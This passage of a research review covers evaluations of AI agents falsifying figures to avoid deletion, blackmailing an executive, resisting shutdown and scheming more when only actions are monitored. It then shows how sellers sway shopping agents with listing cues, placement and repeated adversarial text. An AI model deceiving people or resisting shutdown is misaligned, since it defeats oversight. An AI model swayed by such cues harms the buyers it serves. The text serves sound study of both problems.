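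A large change in the rate of harmful behavior does not always indicate a near-tie, because a change to the setup can also give the model a new reason to act or alter what it can do. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues tested whether agents would covertly pursue goals such as avoiding deletion. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3 Pro prepares a budget summary in which the cheapest option is to delete the model itself. The model falsified the figures in 3% of runs, and in 59% after the researchers added an instruction from a commercial web browser's AI assistant that encouraged the agent to take initiative. The researchers then changed one feature at a time.

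| Version of the scenario | Runs with falsified figures |
|---|---|
| With the added instruction | 59% |
| File-editing tool removed | 7% |
| All tools removed | 63% |
| Threat of deletion removed | 3% |
| Agent's analysis no longer decisive | 7% |

Removing the threat takes away the reason to cheat, so we would expect an agent that responds to incentives to cheat less. Removing the file-editing tool is not a trivial change either, since it alters the available actions. But a lack of means cannot fully explain the drop to 7%, because the rate was just as high with no tools as with all of them. Hopman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour does not come from a robust underlying goal.

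Instructions had a similarly strong effect on small models. Mistral's Ministral 8B blackmailed the executive in 18% of runs under the standard prompt and in 68% when the prompt added that all strategies were acceptable, including the use of personal information. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose from 28% to 61%. Permission is a reason to act, so these increases do not show that the models were nearly indifferent.

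More oversight can also increase misbehaviour. In some versions of the budget scenario, Gemini falsified figures more often after the user said they would read the spreadsheet later. Its written reasoning suggests that the remark made it notice that it could edit the file first. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *SchemeArena* that several closed models schemed more when the prompt said that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning. A researcher who treated a remark about oversight as harmless background could therefore get a different rate of misbehaviour without knowing why.

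### When the scorer misses the behaviour

A reported rate can also change because the model misbehaves in a different way. Research agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, studied the blackmail scenario by editing parts of the prompt that other tests leave fixed. They ran separate classifiers to check whether GPT-4.1 used the affair as leverage in any form. The table compares the scenario's official score with that broader measure.

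| Edit to the prompt | Runs per version | Official blackmail score | Any use of the affair as leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three instructions removed | 50 | 78% → 26% | 96% → 90% |
| Private reasoning described as monitored | 80 | 85% → 60% | 94% → 86% |

The official scorer counts a response as blackmail only if the model emails the executive, the response contains the word "blackmail" or "leverage", and a grader model classifies it as blackmail. After the edits, GPT-4.1 more often told a sympathetic colleague about the affair and urged him to pressure the executive, which the scorer did not count. Neither fall in the broader measure was statistically significant, though a small real decrease is possible.

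The edits were short, but they removed instructions that encouraged the model to work independently, act without waiting for confirmation and consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The agents also tried a neutral edit, replacing the sentence about independence with a bland one of the same length. In 40 runs of each version, the official score fell from 73% to 55%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the use of leverage rose from 85% to 90%.

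The scoring rule also explains an apparent failure to reproduce a result. *From 8B to Frontier* gives GPT-4.1 a blackmail rate of 91%, but the model's official score in the agents' first test was 70%. The 91% figure uses only the grader's verdict, while the official score also checks for particular words and an email to the executive. By the grader's verdict alone, GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 18 of the agents' 20 runs, or 90%.

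The agents could not reproduce one of their own early findings. In the first test, removing an instruction seemed to cut Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to shutdown from 88% to 55%. When they repeated the test with more runs and a more reliable classifier, the rates were 78% with the instruction and 75% without it. The first result came from a measurement error, not from instability in the model's choices.

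### Estimating effects instead of one rate

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, propose measuring how much each feature of a scenario changes the odds of bad behaviour. Their work at the UK AI Security Institute covers 23 models and 11 test environments. In one of these, an assistant picks out important Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. They varied 12 features independently and at random, collected 628,653 runs and fitted the formula

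log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here p is the chance of unsanctioned behaviour, meaning an action the model takes on its own that people would disapprove of. The constant b is the starting level for one model in one environment, and each c is the effect of one feature. This has the same form as the random utility formula for two options, with b as the starting gap between acting and not acting.

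When effects are measured as changes in odds, a feature can have the same effect on a model far from its threshold as on one close to it. If a conflict of goals multiplies the odds by 5, a rate of 2% rises to 9%, while a rate of 40% rises to 77%. Comparing the changes in percentage points would make the second model look much more sensitive to the conflict, when it only started nearer to an even split.

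Giving the model a goal, or goals that conflict with people's, had some of the largest effects. In 92% of the cases where either feature clearly affected a model in a given environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour. Threats to replace the model had less consistent effects. Changing the name of the tag around the model's written reasoning, which should not matter, had very little effect on average.

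That last result can be consistent with the effect of the company's name on Llama, because the formula gives each feature a single effect across all the environments it covers. A name that increases misbehaviour in one scenario and reduces it in another would have an average effect near zero, though it could still change the result of either scenario.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked how much of the behaviour depends on features that would matter to a strategic agent, such as threats, oversight and conflicting goals. These accounted for slightly more than half of what the 12 features explained. The remainder was not all arbitrary, because the other features included explicit instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to consult people, and following such instructions is a response to a reason, even if not a strategic one.

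#### The risk of circular analysis

The environments produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour at first, so Järviniemi and colleagues had to modify them until some appeared. This can create false effects. If a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, some of the final misbehaviour rate will come from quirks of that exact prompt. Removing the threat also disrupts those quirks, so the rate may fall even if the threat itself had no influence on the model. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each adjustment on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

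Ruan and colleagues ran a greater risk of this error. They built 400 scenarios and found that an explicit long-term goal was the strongest driver of scheming. But they had first run candidate scenarios with a goal and a hint to pursue it, and kept only those in which at least one of four models schemed. This selection probably inflated the rates with the goal, and could explain some of the drop when the goal was removed. *Propensity Inference*, which used a more careful design, also found a strong effect of goals, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole result.

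Estimating effects does not show how often bad behaviour happens in ordinary use, because the 11 environments came from a search for such behaviour. Some models also said they suspected they were being tested. Labels can mislead too. In one environment, recent Claude models counted as misbehaving for not sending an email the user had requested, even though they had often asked the user for clarification.

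### Two readings of a large spread

Llama's 88.7-point spread on the insider-trading scenario has two possible explanations. Llama may have a consistent disposition that is almost balanced between making the trade and refusing it, so that small differences in wording change its choice. Or it may have no settled disposition towards insider trading, and each wording may produce its own answer.

The size of the effects favours the second explanation. A 280-fold change in the odds is large, and even changing the company's name from Meridian Partners to Phoenix Asset Management multiplied Llama's odds of trading by about 10. Telling Ministral 8B that all strategies were acceptable multiplied its odds of blackmail by almost the same factor. The comparison is rough because the models and scenarios differ, but a company's name should have far less influence than explicit permission. Llama's steady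 answers on both the published text and much shorter versions also suggest that it often clearly favoured one option, though which one depended on the version.

The refusals that changed with the seed fit the first explanation better. Nothing in the request changed, and the flips were concentrated on copyright requests, where the reasons for and against refusing may be nearly balanced.

The distinction matters for developers who want to fix the behaviour. If a model is near its threshold, modest training or a clear instruction should make it refuse under every wording. If the model responds to each wording separately, a fix that works on the tested wording may not change its answers to others.

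Researchers could separate the two explanations directly by changing a real reason in small steps under many wordings. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* describes the first half of such an experiment. The researchers told three models the probability of an audit, from 0 to 95%, and blackmail fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the probability rose. If they repeated this with 36 versions of the scenario, a model near its threshold should stop blackmailing under all of them at a fairly low audit probability. A model without a settled disposition would still blackmail under some wordings when an audit was almost certain, and would not blackmail under others at any audit probability.

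## How sellers and attackers can exploit near-tied choices

A seller can get an agent to choose its product more often without making the product much better, by changing only the choices that are already close. A fixed boost to one option's score reverses only the greedy choices with gaps smaller than the boost. A position bias works the same way, but here a seller or attacker decides which option benefits.

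### How a small push wins many sales

Suppose 1,000 buyers each send an agent to choose between two pairs of headphones, and each agent values them exactly as its buyer does. The difference in value between the two pairs varies across buyers and follows a normal distribution centered on zero, so each seller gets 500 sales. One seller then adds a sentence to its listing that makes its headphones seem $3 more valuable to every agent, though the headphones haven't changed. The seller earns $30 on each sale.

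| Standard deviation of the gaps | Extra sales | Seller's extra profit | Average loss per diverted buyer | Total loss to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 433 | $13,000 | $1.24 | $540 |
| $5 | 226 | $6,800 | $1.46 | $330 |
| $50 | 24 | $720 | $1.50 | $36 |

The seller earns 18 times as much from the same sentence in the first market as in the last, because far more choices in the first are nearly tied. No buyer loses more than $3. The seller gains at least $20 for every dollar that buyers lose, mostly at the rival's expense.

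The seller could also use the sentence to raise its price. If it charges $3 more, it keeps its original 500 sales and earns an extra $1,500. In the market with a standard deviation of $50, this earns more than the 24 extra sales would, and all 500 customers pay the full $3. Small losses per buyer are therefore typical when products are similar and prices stay the same, but sellers can raise their prices.

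A rival seller can also respond by adding an equally effective sentence, which cancels the effect of the first. Prices may shift even when the agent has no bias to exploit. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market in which an agent always picks the best product for its buyer, and shows that some sellers may still charge more than they would without AI. A full estimate of the harm would have to include these responses.

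An experiment on people has some of the same features. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a study by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, in which conversational persuasion led people to choose randomly sponsored e-books much more often than ordinary search placement did. The share of participants who preferred keeping their book to taking $1 did not decline significantly. A sponsor can thus gain clearly while any loss to the buyer is too small for the experiment to detect.

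### What a sentence in a listing is worth

In October 2026, Buecheler and colleagues measured such influences in money. They paired products with the same price, rating and specifications and added a one-sentence cue to one listing in each pair. They then raised the cued product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it half the time. The premium at that point is the cue's price-equivalent. The two products in each pair carried the cue equally often and appeared first equally often. The 113,472 trials covered seven models and twelve product pairs, six of headphones and six of coffee machines.

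Researchers usually measure a cue by counting how often the product with the cue is chosen at equal prices. Two matched products are nearly tied, so even a weak cue can decide almost every choice between them. The table shows both measures for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

| Sentence added to the listing | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% |
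| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| A note that each unit has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% |
| Best-seller claim, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "#1 best-selling" claim, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% |

When prices were equal, agents chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time for six of the cues tested, but the price premium that cancelled each cue's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The note about the serial number gives a buyer no reason to prefer the headphones, yet agents chose the pair with the note in 99% of ties. A 2% premium cancelled that effect. The stronger best-seller claim could offset a premium of about $28 on a $130 pair.

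In the last row, the other product's listing stated the same fact as a loss ("1 out of 10 buyers returns it"). This framing won fewer choices at equal price than the low-stock notice but offset a premium 14 times as large. The model also responded much less to price with this framing than with no cue. If each cue only added a fixed amount to a product's score, the cue that won more choices at equal price would also have offset the larger premium. Some sentences therefore seem to reduce how much price matters, which can affect choices that were not close.

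#### Differences between models

The same expert recommendation offset a price difference of 19.8% for GPT-4o, 14.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.6% for Claude Sonnet. These figures depend on how sensitive each model is to price as well as how strongly the recommendation influences it. Claude Sonnet chose the recommended headphones 75% of the time when prices were equal, so the recommendation did influence it, but it also responded strongly to small price differences.

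Amazon's small Nova Micro kept choosing the headphones with the best-seller claim even when they cost more than twice as much. It also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the price difference was 10%, so its large price-equivalents (the price increases a claim can offset) mostly reflect insensitivity to price. Buecheler and colleagues advise against ranking models by price-equivalents alone.

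The decision model JEV had a different pattern again. The strongest best-seller claim was worth 15.4%, the expert recommendation 1.5%, and the "9 out of 10" framing nothing, so a seller who tests a cue on one model cannot assume it will work on another.

#### The price of first place

Sellers write the product descriptions, but the platform decides which product is listed first. To measure the advantage of being first, Buecheler and colleagues used two identical products with no cues and raised the price of the first. The price premium that cancelled the advantage was 1.0% for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet, 1.9% for Claude Haiku, 3.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and 14.0% for GPT-4o mini. For Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, even an 80% premium did not cancel it.

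For a $130 product, being listed first offsets a price difference of $1.30 with GPT-4o and about $18 with GPT-4o mini. Platforms can charge sellers for the top position, and buyers who use GPT-4o mini, the cheaper model, have more to lose.

#### When a cue is a good reason

A high price-equivalent does not prove that the agent made a mistake. A product that 100,000 people have bought may well be more reliable than an unknown one, and a careful shopper might pay extra for that. Buecheler and colleagues describe their measure as one of influence, which includes the effect of any real information in the cue.

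Some results suggest that GPT-4o treats the claims as evidence. A recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6% on a coffee machine, while one from audio experts was worth 1.9%. The "9 out of 10" framing is better evidence of a bias, since both listings gave the same return rate. Other rewordings that left the fact unchanged, such as "1 in 4 shoppers" instead of "25% of shoppers", had no effect.

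A claim may be false even when it is reasonable to respond to it. The experiment treated every cue as true, but an agent that sees only the listing cannot check a claimed number of customers. A dishonest seller can easily add such a claim.

The percentages are rough. The best-seller claim with 10,000 customers was worth 10% on one pair of headphones and more than 26% on another, and rewording the shopping request changed some values by up to 8 points. A seller can still use the method to choose a cue. When the researchers picked the best of nine cues for each of five pairs and retested it, the chosen cue was worth 13.3 points more than the average of the nine.

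### Position, tags and nudges in simulated shops

Real shops offer more than two products, and the products differ in several ways at once. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025; results from the October version) studies such choices in a mock shop called ACES. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to buy one of eight products shown on a page in two rows. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags.

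They then fitted a conditional logit formula, which gives each feature a weight in the product's score. If a feature adds c to the score and each unit of log price subtracts k, a seller can raise its price by

exp(c/k) − 1

without losing its share. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row added 1.224 and k was 1.623, which gives a price rise of 113%. The corresponding figures were 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini.

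The platform's "Overall Pick" tag had an even larger effect on Gemini. The next table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

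The models were slightly less likely to choose products with a sponsored tag, but sponsored products usually get better positions. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its share of Claude's choices about fivefold, which far outweighs the tag's effect.

These position effects are much larger than the 1% that first place was worth to GPT-4o. How much a position is worth depends on the products being compared as well as the model. When two products are identical except for price, a small premium can decide the choice. When eight products also differ in brand, rating and reviews, price is only one of several differences, so it takes a much larger price change to offset a better position.

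Allouah and colleagues also tested whether models pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical products. When one product was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to pick it in more than 25% of trials and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 in more than 63%. Errors were much rarer with a 10% discount. A seller may therefore gain less from a small price cut than from a better position.

#### Rewriting a description

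To see what sellers could do on their own, Allouah and colleagues had a second AI agent rewrite one product's description, using the sales of all eight products. It was not allowed to invent features. The buying agents then repeated the same 200 trials with the new description. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini.

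The effects varied widely around these averages. The new text made no significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product and model, but it raised an iPhone cover's share by 23.6 percentage points with Gemini. The experiment allowed only one rewrite per product, so a seller who kept trying would probably find more such gains.

Sellers cannot rely on such gains for long. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales shifted considerably between products even though no seller had changed anything, and the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

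Sellers can gain a similar advantage by responding quickly when agents receive offers one after another. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026), agents in the simulated market studied in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) favoured the first proposal so strongly that a fast response was 10 to 30 times as advantageous as quality.

#### Nudges work better when products match

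If the argument about leverage is right, the same nudge should sway more choices as the products become more alike. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. It uses a system called ABxLab, which alters web pages before an agent sees them. In more than 80,000 trials, 17 models compared two products in a simulated shop and put one in the cart. Some pages carried a nudge, such as "This product is a best seller!"

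The researchers used ordinary pairs, pairs with equal ratings, and those same equal-rating pairs with equal prices as well. The table shows how many percentage points a nudge added, on average, to the agent's chance of choosing the product.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
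| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |

For 15 of the 17 models, the effect was larger when the two products had equal ratings and prices than in ordinary pairs. One of the two exceptions, GPT-4.1 Nano, almost always chose whichever product it viewed first, which left little for a nudge to change. In the matched pairs, most of the other models more often chose the product they viewed second.

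Ratings and prices also had large effects. A higher rating added 81 points for o4-mini, and with equal ratings, a lower price added 93 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Whether there was a difference seemed to matter much more than its size. This suggests that some agents roughly follow a sequence, choosing the product with the higher rating, then the lower price if ratings are tied, then the nudge if prices are tied too. Such an agent would respond to a nudge only in an exact tie, whereas an agent that adds up scores would also respond when the gap is small.

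Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily swayed than people. The difference is clearest for ratings and prices, which are sensible reasons to choose a product. Several nudges, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", were also good reasons to buy. On the ordinary pairs, nudges moved the 30 people tested by 9.9 points, more than they moved nine of the 17 models. The researchers did not test people on the matched pairs, where the models responded most.

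### What a wide gap protects against

In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with a clear preference is safe, as these experiments might suggest. They gave JEV and three small open systems questions with known answers, on subjects from law to the choice of a software tool, and kept only those that each system first answered correctly. For each question, they set one wrong option as the target. They then added short background text that fitted the question but didn't change the correct answer, and counted how often the system switched to the target.

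A single neutral sentence redirected 2.2% to 8.4% of the correct decisions, while a single sentence aimed at the target redirected 16% to 22%. With up to 64 attempts per decision, the researchers redirected 61.4% to 73.2%. The next table sorts the results of these repeated attempts by the probability each system had initially assigned to the correct answer.

| Initial probability of the correct answer | JEV | OpenSourceJev | Von | Qwen3 1.7B |
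|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| 70% to 90% | 77.9% | 78.8% | 71.9% | 84.6% |
| 90% or more | 45.5% | 67.3% | 59.7% | 59.3% |

More confident decisions changed less often, but even in the last row the added text changed about half or more of them, many by a wide margin. In 36% of JEV's most confident decisions, it lowered the probability of the correct answer from at least 90% to at most 30% and raised that of the wrong answer to at least 70%, a shift of at least 3 logits between the two.

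The number of attempts explains part of the difference between 2% and 61%. If each neutral sentence had an independent 2.2% chance of changing any decision, trying 64 of them would redirect 76% of decisions. An aimed sentence redirected 17% of JEV's decisions, so 64 independent attempts at that rate would have redirected nearly all of them. But decisions varied in how easily they could be changed, and 39% stayed the same whatever the researchers tried.

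These rates may not apply directly to shopping agents. The three open systems have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and all four systems choose without writing out their reasoning. A high probability or a wide logit margin also does not prove a wide value gap between the options. Independent raters judged 91.6% of a sample of the successful texts to be natural and free of evidence that would change the answer, so a few of the flips may have been reasonable.

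Tool choice was one of JEV's weakest points. Repeated attempts redirected 86% of tool choices, compared with 40% of legal decisions. Text written to attack one system, when used unchanged on systems with a different underlying model, still redirected 21% to 31% of decisions. An attacker who cannot test an agent directly can therefore practise on a different one.

A wide gap between options protects an agent against accidental influences, such as a change in their order, a rounding error or a stray sentence. It also makes weak cues useless, as the 2% premium did with the serial number. But if somebody can choose the text and keep trying, a wide gap mainly raises the number of attempts they need. Sellers can often do this, because they write their own listings and can buy access to many of the models that shoppers use.

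### Exploitation over many transactions

A push that costs a buyer little in one purchase can cost a lot when repeated. In the earlier market with a standard deviation of $5, the average loss across all buyers was about 33 cents. An agent that made 500 such purchases a year would lose its owner about $165, although it would never lose more than $3 on a single purchase.

#### Cycles of trades

The best-known form of repeated exploitation is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers headphones A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by more than $1. If the agent owns A, a trader can offer to swap it for C if the agent pays $1, then swap C for B and B for A on the same terms. The agent gains by its own valuation in every trade, but ends up with the headphones it started with and $3 less.

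*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) shows how to calculate the loss from a consumer's purchases. In its example, with prices taken as dollars, a consumer buys basket A for $11 when basket B costs $8. At different prices, the consumer buys B for $9 when A costs $7. A trader who bought each basket at its lower price and sold it to the consumer at the higher one would pay $15 and receive $20. The consumer's loss is therefore $5, a quarter of what they spent.

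The circular choices that Chawla and colleagues found could in principle let a trader make money by charging an agent for each trade in the cycle. But their models never paid for anything, so the experiment does not show that this would work. An agent that remembers its earlier trades might also refuse to repeat the cycle.

Near-ties alone are hard to turn into a money pump, a series of trades that drains an agent's money. An agent that values A only 10 cents more than B will not pay $1 to switch from B to A, and a trader cannot predict flips that come from random noise. A steady bias is easier to exploit. If an agent will pay up to $1.30 more for whichever product is listed first, a platform that keeps reversing the list could charge it up to that amount for each switch between two identical products. This could matter for an agent that adjusts an investment portfolio every day, but hardly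 for one that buys a single pair of headphones.

A seller can exploit a model's inconsistent forecasts in a single round of bets. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise and a 50% chance that it will not. Someone could sell it a bet that pays $1 on each outcome, for 60 and 50 cents, collecting $1.10 and paying out $1 whichever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest such guaranteed profit for sets of forecasts about stock returns. They found substantial inconsistency, which irrelevant details in the prompt could increase about tenfold.

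#### Why checks on single purchases miss it

A single diverted purchase looks sensible to an auditor because the product meets the request and is worth at most $3 less to the buyer than the alternative. The agent's explanation may also be accurate, though incomplete, since a product that nearly ties with the best one has real advantages.

The pattern is visible only in total sales. If the two products are equally good on average, an auditor would usually be able to detect a 73% share instead of 50% after about 36 purchases. But an auditor rarely knows that they are equally good, and so cannot tell from sales figures alone whether a product sells more because it is better or because of an effective sentence.

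The problem is worse when many buyers use the same model. A sales trick that works on some people fails on others, but a sentence that changes one copy's choice will tend to change the choice of other copies in the same situation. Affonso argues that this gives attackers one predictable target instead of many scattered ones.

Affonso also simulated a market in which a platform and six sellers each learned by trial and error what earned them the most. The buyers' agent followed a formula with fixed biases towards certain positions, tags and descriptions. Consumer surplus (the quality of the chosen product minus its price) fell by 37% when both sides learned and by 27% when only the platform did. It rose by almost 10% when only the sellers learned, because the platform still ranked products by quality and the better sellers could put more effort into their descriptions.

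The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumed biases. Affonso made position count 8 to 10 times as much as ordinary differences in quality and price, so the simulated agent often passed over clearly better products. An agent like GPT-4o in the two-product test, for which first place was worth 1%, would probably cause its buyers a much smaller loss. The simulation still illustrates a difficulty for competition authorities, who usually look for an agreement or other coordination. The platform and the sellers never communicated, and each only repeated what had earned it more.

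## Ways to handle near-tied choices

Careful engineering can remove some of the influences on a near-tied choice, but the options remain close, so the designer still has to decide how the agent should handle them. The agent can collect more answers, report a tie, apply a tie-breaking rule or ask the user. The best approach depends largely on whether the user is also nearly indifferent between the options.

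### Sampling and voting

An operator can run the agent many times and take its most common choice. If the agent picks one option with probability p, showing that p differs from one half at the usual 5% significance level takes about

n = 0.96 / (p − 0.5)²

runs. This gives about 95 runs for a 60/40 split and about 2,400 for a 52/48 split. Even then, the test would detect the preference only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many runs.

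Picking the favoured option takes fewer runs than proving that the agent favours it. A majority vote over 25 runs picks the favoured option 85% of the time if the agent has a 60% chance of choosing it on each run, but only 58% of the time if that chance is 52%.

Voting needs the most runs when the agent values the options almost equally. Suppose the noise scale is $10. Under the random utility formula, a 60/40 split then means a value gap of about $4, and a 52/48 split means a gap of about 80 cents. Acting on a single run loses an average of $1.62 at 60/40 and 38 cents at 52/48, which is the most that voting could save. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies to document searches the general rule that one should stop gathering evidence once even perfect information would be worth less than it costs. By this rule, if each run costs one cent, the operator should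 do no more than 38 runs for the 52/48 choice, which is far too few to reliably show which option the agent favors.

Voting also cannot remove a position bias that every run shares, so half of the runs should present the options in reverse order. Answers that report a tie further increase the number of runs needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which deals with people comparing two models' answers, discards ties. If a third of the answers are ties, collecting 95 decisive votes takes about 143 runs.

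### Letting the agent report a tie

If an agent can answer "equally good", the surrounding program can decide what happens next. This works only if the model recognises ties and reports them, and models differ widely in how well they do so.

Hosseini and colleagues gave four models a person's ranking that contained ties and asked for the person's top few items. They chose the number so that the cut-off fell inside a tied group. A model could list the whole group or break the tie to return the exact number requested. In a separate prompt, they asked whether one of the tied items belonged in the top few, with "uncertain" as a possible answer.

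| Model | Kept the tied group together | Answered "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 63% |

Each figure comes from about 30 answers, so small differences mean little. When the researchers asked for the list and then allowed only a "yes" or "no" answer about the tied item, all four models answered "yes" at least 90% of the time. These ties were written into the ranking, and a model may be worse at detecting when it values two products equally.

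Adding an explicit "not enough information" option can lead a model to choose it even when the information is sufficient. In another test, the models had to work out from a list of comparisons whether a person preferred one item to another. With the option available, all four models almost always recognised the pairs that the list left open. But Claude's accuracy on pairs that the list did settle fell from 100% to 33%, because it often chose the new option for those too.

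Training can also teach a model to report indecision in the wrong cases. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, or to flip a coin. The models chose the coin far less often than people did, and rewording that option as "I need more information" made little difference. Four open models fine-tuned on 3,960 human decisions did begin to choose the coin, but more than 60% of those choices were in cases where the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. Some mismatch is unavoidable, since different people hesitate over different cases.

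A reported tie can also hide a real difference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge model scored answers one at a time and often gave two of them the same score. The judge then directly compared the answers in 3,662 such pairs where a reference evaluation favoured one. It gave a verdict 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. The coarse scoring scale was part of the problem, so a designer could ask for a direct comparison, with the answers shown in both orders, before accepting a tie.

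The agent should also be able to report what kind of tie it has found. A program could offer "either will do", "strong reasons on both sides" and "a fact is missing" as separate answers, and only the first should lead to an automatic tie-break.

### Choosing a tie-breaking rule

The program around the model can break a tie by a fixed rule, a random draw or a secondary criterion. The table compares these three methods for a shopping agent.

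| Rule | Reproducible | Fair to sellers | How a seller could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, such as alphabetical order | Yes | No, the same seller wins every time | Rename the product |
| Random draw | Yes, if the program records the seed | Yes, on average | List the same product several times |
| Secondary criterion, such as delivery time | Yes, while the data stay the same | Depends on the criterion | Improve slightly, or make a false claim |

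A fixed tie-breaking rule is the easiest to audit, but it sends every tied sale to the same seller. It does little harm when an agent picks between two equivalent files on its owner's computer, because nobody is competing to be chosen.

A random draw should happen outside the model, because a model told to pick at random may keep its usual bias. Dickerson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models failed to randomise their moves in games such as rock-paper-scissors. The program can compute the draw from the order number and a secret key, so that an auditor with the key can repeat it later but sellers cannot predict it. The draw should be between sellers rather than listings, because a seller who lists the same product five times would otherwise beat a single rival with one listing 83% of the time.

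Breaking near-ties by a secondary criterion benefits the buyer. If the agent favors the longer free return period, for example, a seller can win a tie by offering an extra day. The agent must be able to verify the criterion, which rules out a claimed number of customers. Some products will still tie on that criterion, so the program also needs a final random draw.

None of these rules is a strong defence against persuasive text. In the earlier market where the gaps had a standard deviation of $5, one sentence that added $3 to a product's apparent value won its seller 226 extra sales. If the program picks at random whenever the apparent gap is below $1, the seller still gains 222 sales, because most of the affected choices no longer look tied. Raising the limit to $5 cuts the gain to 145, but picking at random that often would cost buyers an average of 78 cents each even without the sentence,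 more than twice the 33 cents that the sentence cost them.

### Asking the user

Two options can look equal to the agent only because it doesn't know what the user wants. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for when to ask. The agent estimates the expected value of its best choice now, V, and the average value of its best choice after hearing the answer, V′. With c as the cost of the question to the user, it asks if

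V′ − V > c

In the earlier example, an agent chooses between a quiet flat and one close to work. If the flat that suits the tenant's priority is worth $200 a month more to them than the other, and the agent thinks both priorities are equally likely, the flats have the same expected value. A guess would be wrong half the time, though, so learning the tenant's priority is worth $100 a month. If two pairs of headphones differ in value by at most $1 for any buyer, learning the buyer's preference is worth at most 50 cents, or one minute of their time at $30 an hour. An agent that asked whenever it was unsure would treat both choices the same way.

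Dong and colleagues compared their rule with fixed confidence thresholds and other methods, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a guessing game that mixed animals worth 1 point with medical diagnoses worth 10, the rule scored 14.14 and the best fixed threshold scored 11.49. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned method in 18 of 20 conditions. It depends on the model's estimates of what the user might want, so it can fail if they leave out a possibility.

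#### A clarifying question in financial advice

Asking the user a question can also help when their own answers are unstable. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) had seven models recommend how much of a household's savings to hold in stocks. They used 800 real US households from a survey that asked the same people twice, two years apart, how much financial risk they would take. In the wider survey, 41% changed their answer. When the researchers changed only that answer, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating the same prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the larger shifts were mostly consistent responses to the changed answer rather than near-tie flips.

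The researchers then tested remedies on 200 of the households. Each model received the client's previous answer and a new one that was one level away on the four-level scale. If asked, the client said the new answer was a mistake in one version and a deliberate change in another.

| Method | Swing caused by a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
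| Tell the model that such answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Ask one clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

The last column shows the response relative to advising at once. Warning the model about unreliable answers weakened its response to both mistakes and real changes. In the main group of households, the warning also raised the recommended share from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all risk. Asking the question avoided this trade-off because the reply showed whether the change was a mistake or real. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the information.

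Bakshi and colleagues tested a best case, because they supplied the question and scripted clear replies. In practice, an agent has to detect that a question is needed, and the client may not know which answer reflects their attitude.

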